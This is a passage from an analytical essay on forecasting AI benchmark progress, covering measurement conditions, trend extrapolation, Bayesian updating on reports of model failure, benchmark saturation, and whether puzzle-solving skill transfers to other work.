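| Does performance improve with effort or with newer models? | Scores stay flat as both increase | Scores are low but rising |
| What would refute it? | The author names a test and a score | No result would count |

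Conditions matter because a score measures more than the model. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes a test score roughly as

score = h(θ; p, r, j) + error

Here θ is the model's ability, p is the prompt and harness, r is the compute budget, and j is the scoring method. The function h depends on the test and its version. GPT-5.2's score for direct answers on Pencil Puzzle Bench rose from 0.33% to 27% when only r changed. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed p. "The model cannot do it" is a claim about θ, so anyone who makes it has to rule out the other factors as the cause of the failure.

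A model may also fail a puzzle because it doesn't attempt the full solution. Dubach (2025), in *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, quotes Sean Goedecke, who found that models given a large Tower of Hanoi often concluded early on that hundreds of steps were too many and did not start. Goedecke argues that eight disks and ten disks therefore test different things, because the model has to work through the method at eight but looks for a way around it at ten. Readers can check for this only if the researchers publish some of the failed answers.

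People often overlook the age of the models, which is easy to check. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compares ways of using earlier test scores to predict scores in the next month or year. Methods that used the dates of the earlier results did substantially better than an average of all past results. For Sudoku-Extreme, averaging the three early zeros with GPT-6 Astra's 68% would give 17%, a score that no tested model has received.

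Kong and colleagues answered the last question well by stating which violation rate on which kind of test would prove them wrong. Publishing a list of dated claims, along with the number expected to hold, is also good practice. A person who expects four out of five to hold is easier to score than one who is sure of all five. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, urged experts to put their forecasts for 2024 and 2025 on record because progress in language models had surprised most of them in 2022 and 2023.

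### Reading a trend from low scores

A score of zero is little evidence of how far a model is from success. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that each test covers only a limited range of difficulty. If the puzzles are much too hard, a model close to solving them and one nowhere near will both score zero. The paper addresses this by placing models on a common scale, so that progress on easier tests is visible before scores on the hard one rise.

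Once scores start to move, a forecast depends heavily on the choice of trend line. In late 2024, when the AI Digest opened the forecasting survey that Epoch AI later analyzed, the best score on FrontierMath, the set of hard math problems, was 2%. It rose to 24% once OpenAI's o3 results came in. A year later it was 40.7%. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2025 had used these figures to predict the score in September 2026.

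A forecaster can extrapolate by adding the same number of percentage points each month, or by multiplying the odds (the ratio of solved to unsolved problems) by the same factor each month. As the share of problems solved rose from 2% to 40.7% in a year, the odds rose from 0.020 to 0.69, a factor of about 34. At that rate, the odds would grow by a factor of about 14 over the next nine months, reaching about 9.6, or 91% of problems solved.

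| Starting score | Same gain in points | Same growth in odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, before o3 | 70% | 91% |
| 24%, after o3 | 53% | 55% |

The actual score was 94%, according to Todd. The method based on odds did very well from one starting point and badly from the other, although the two starting scores are only weeks apart. Even the worst of the four forecasts would have given a forecaster reason not to treat the 2% as a ceiling.

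Ignoring the trend was a common mistake in the AI Digest's survey. The median forecast for Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, was 20 points too low. Some respondents who explained their forecasts had focused on how hard the tasks were instead of extending the trend. They also thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores on a hacking test. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, some expected scores to rise quickly to about 90%, as they often do once they start to climb, but the best score was 81%.

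*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that extending a trend assumes continuity, so the method cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. It recommends comparing several independent trends, but the data for this can be scarce. Costa tried to build a forecast from 62 AI systems, but only seven had both a public estimate of their training computation and a measured time horizon from METR, an organization that tests AI systems.

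The test may also change. METR revised its time-horizon test, and Costa estimates from seven systems that a model with twice another's horizon on the old version had about 2.3 times the other's horizon on the new one. A forecaster who joined the two sets of results into one trend line would mistake part of the difference between the tests for progress.

### How far one failure report should move a forecast

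Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a language model will do a certain task by a set date. Then a paper reports that current models fail at it. The forecaster judges that such a report has a probability of 0.8 if the task is going to stay unsolved and 0.5 if a model is going to solve it in time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

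P(solved by the date, given the report) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.25 / 0.65 ≈ 38%

The same calculation can be done with whole numbers. If models solve 100 of 200 such tasks in time, and failure reports appear for 50 of the solved tasks and 80 of the unsolved ones, then models go on to solve 50 of the 130 tasks with a report, or 38%.

A failure report is quite likely even for a task that a model will soon solve, because models fail at nearly everything before they succeed at it. That is why the probability for such a task is as high as 0.5.

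The report's strength is the likelihood ratio, here 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. If the paper tested old models on a tight token budget, failure was likely whatever the future held. The two probabilities might then be 0.88 and 0.80, a ratio of 1.1, and the forecast falls only to about 48%. The effect also depends on the starting forecast:

| Forecast before the report | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 1.6 | Ratio 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
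| 10% | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 50% | 48% | 38% | 17% |
| 90% | 89% | 85% | 64% |

A ratio of 5 would need much better evidence than most of the cases provided. The best current models would have to fail with long reasoning, code and feedback, and do no better with ten times the budget.

A forecaster can easily count the same evidence twice. Someone who chose 50% already knowing that current models fail has used most of the evidence in a report of those failures, and should hardly change the forecast. The same mistake can happen when several sources repeat one result. Wang and colleagues published the 0% scores on Sudoku-Extreme, and Ren and Liu, Pathway and TechRadar all repeated them. Treating just three of these as independent reports, each with a ratio of 1.6, would cut a 50% forecast to 20%. Because there was only one test, the forecast should fall no lower than 38%.

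Measurements that seem separate can also come from the same source. In Costa's records, 73% of the quantitative results came from a single METR program. These results are useful, but a flaw in METR's tasks could affect all of them.

### Where the likelihoods could come from

The numbers 0.8 and 0.5 are invented, and better ones are hard to find. One obvious source is the record of earlier tests. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 tests of language models in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and found that 29 (48%) were highly "saturated". The share was 43% among tests less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, though the upward trend was not statistically significant.

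It is tempting to read this as a coin-flip chance that models will solve a given test. But Akhtar and colleagues measure whether the top five models are too close to tell apart, and their index can be high when all five do badly. Take a test of 100 questions on which the best model scores 10% and the fifth-best 8%. Their formula treats it as having √100 = 10 effective questions, so the uncertainty in the gap between the two models is

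√(0.10 × 0.90 / 10 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 10) ≈ 0.128

The gap is 0.02, or 0.156 times the uncertainty, so the index is exp(−0.156²) ≈ 0.98. This counts as very high saturation, which is anything above 0.9, even though no model can solve nine-tenths of the test.

Akhtar and colleagues recognize this and use "stagnation" for tests where the top models' scores have stalled close together, well below the maximum. They add that better models may later raise the scores on such a test. Their sample also leans toward widely used tests. Even a perfect count of solved tests would help only with the starting forecast, because it doesn't measure how often failure reports appear for tasks that AI later solves and for those it doesn't.

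To estimate that, someone would have to collect failure reports as they appear, along with similar tasks that had no such report, and wait to see which tasks models solve. The answer would still be rough. Suppose that after three years models had solved 20 of the tasks and failed to solve another 20, and that 10 of the solved tasks and 16 of the unsolved ones had drawn a failure report. The estimated chance of a report would be 0.5 for solved tasks and 0.8 for unsolved ones, but with so few tasks the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.70 and the second from 0.58 to 0.92. Across those ranges, a 50% forecast could end up anywhere from 25% to 55%.

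The top of that range is above 50%, which would mean that a failure report makes success more likely. That could be right, because researchers tend to write tests that are slightly too hard for current models, since a test that is far too hard can't distinguish between them. A published failure may therefore suggest that the task is within reach, and it also gives developers a target. For ordinary puzzle reports, a ratio between 1 and 2 seems sensible, but this is a judgment, and no data exist to support it.

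### One sudoku question in three versions

A forecaster may gain more from reading the question carefully than from refining the likelihoods. Here are three questions about whether any publicly available language model will solve hard sudoku by the end of 2027. All three use new 9×9 puzzles as difficult as those in Sudoku-Extreme and allow one attempt per puzzle.

- Unaided: Will a model solve at least 95 of 100 puzzles with no tools and at most 100,000 tokens per puzzle?
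- With code: Will a model do so if it may also write and run its own programs?
- Reliable and cheap: Will a model solve at least 99.9% of puzzles without tools, at an average cost of no more than one cent each?

The version with code deserves a probability of about 98%. Norvig's method fits on a page, and today's models can write such a program. The main doubts are whether the model will use the program properly and whether anyone will run the test.

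An estimate of about 85% seems reasonable for the unaided version. GPT-6 Astra solved 34 of 50 puzzles in October 2026, and provider errors caused six of its 16 failures. Without those six, it solved 34 of 44, or 77%. It has more than a year to improve, but 95% is still a demanding standard for one attempt.

A forecaster might give the reliable and cheap version a 15% chance. The failure rate would have to fall from 32% to 0.1%, a factor of 320, while the cost fell from $1.42 to one cent, a factor of 142. Developers also have little reason to try, because an exact solver already solves these puzzles in microseconds. If this version allowed code, the probability would again be much higher, since the model could write a solver once and reuse it for every puzzle.

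These percentages are rough, and another forecaster might move any of them by ten points. Still, the gap between 98% and 15% is much larger than the effect of any single failure report in the Bayesian example. Two people can also argue at length without noticing that one means the code version and the other means the reliable version.

A standard of 99.9% also requires a bigger test. A model that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of getting 100 puzzles in a row right, so a perfect score on 100 puzzles doesn't show that a model is right 99.9% of the time. To rule out a failure rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence, a model must solve about 3,000 puzzles without a mistake, which would cost more than $4,000 with GPT-6 Astra.

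Experts are just as sensitive to wording. The *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others about the full automation of labor. The second group gave much later dates. But a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so much of the difference must come from how the question was worded.

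### How far puzzle results carry over

A strong objection to drawing any general lesson from AI's success with these puzzles is that puzzles are ideal for reinforcement learning (training by reward). A computer can generate new sudokus without limit and check every answer instantly, but nobody can write a comparable checker for a negotiation or a research plan. On this view, AI was always going to solve puzzles early, and its success with them is little evidence of how it will do on untidy work.

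Experiments on small models give this objection some support. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained copies of a model with 4 billion parameters on one subject at a time, with 5,000 problems in each, and then tested the copies on all four subjects. The logic problems were about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. The gains in percentage points were:

| Trained on | Math test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
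|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Only training on puzzles improved puzzle scores much. If leading models behave the same way, a sudden rise in their puzzle scores could mean that their developers added puzzles to the training, not that the models got better at reasoning in general. Larger models may generalize better, though, and companies rarely say what they train on.

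In the other direction, training on puzzles raised the math score by 18 points, but training on each of the other subjects raised it by about that much or more, so the gain may not come from puzzle skills in particular. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model already knew a lot of math from its original training, and that almost any kind of practice brought it out.

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, found better evidence of transfer. They took an open model with 7 billion parameters and gave it further training on four kinds of puzzle, with no math problems at all. They then counted how many very hard math problems it could solve at least once in 32 attempts:

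| Stage of training | Hard math problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before puzzle training | 16% |
| After copying worked puzzle solutions | 23% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning on puzzles | 29% |
| After reinforcement learning with a bonus for unusual correct solutions | 36% |

The bonus for unusual solutions helped because it brought back two habits that ordinary reinforcement learning had weakened. After that earlier stage, the model tried out tentative ideas 70% less often on the math problems and backtracked 80% less often than before. It had learned to push ahead with one approach, which works well on familiar puzzles.

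A stronger reasoning model wrote the worked solutions, so part of the first gain may have come from that model rather than from the puzzles. The later gains are harder to dismiss, but one success in 32 attempts is a lenient standard, and math is closely related to puzzles.

Puzzle training seems to help less on tasks that are less like the puzzles. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that puzzle training helped with math but not with programming. In *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025), training on sudoku raised the average math score by only 0.85%, and training on any of the puzzles slightly lowered scores in applied and computational math.

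The results on paid work support the same conclusion. Hong and colleagues give three reasons why test scores overstate models' usefulness: test designers aim to measure progress over earlier models rather than whether models meet the standard of human work, they choose tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train for the test. In November 2026, Hong found that even the top two models on Epoch AI's own index of test results did not meet Epoch's standard for employees.

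But the objection can be overstated. Todd expected a large gap between solving hard math problems with known answers and having new insights, but AI crossed it within months. Many respondents to the AI Digest's survey expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to double or triple in 2025, but it grew about 4.8 times. Customers were evidently finding uses for AI outside puzzles, although revenue doesn't measure how well the models did the work.

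The most useful question about a new task is therefore how easily someone can check the result. Programming, formal proofs and staff scheduling resemble sudoku in this respect, so the history of puzzles is a fair guide to them, but it is a poor guide to work that only an experienced person can judge. Success at sudoku is weak evidence that a model can run a project, and pessimists should have been just as cautious about treating failure at sudoku as evidence that it couldn't.

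The other serious objection is survivorship bias. The table lists claims that people argued about and leaves out those that held up without much argument. A forecaster who concluded from the table that failure reports are worthless would be generalizing from an unrepresentative sample, much as the critics did.

This is a good reason not to lower the likelihood ratio from 1.6 to 1.1 because of the history alone. Problems with the test itself could still justify lowering it. Whatever happened to earlier claims, a reader can check in the paper whether the models were out of date, whether they ran out of tokens and whether the puzzles had solutions.
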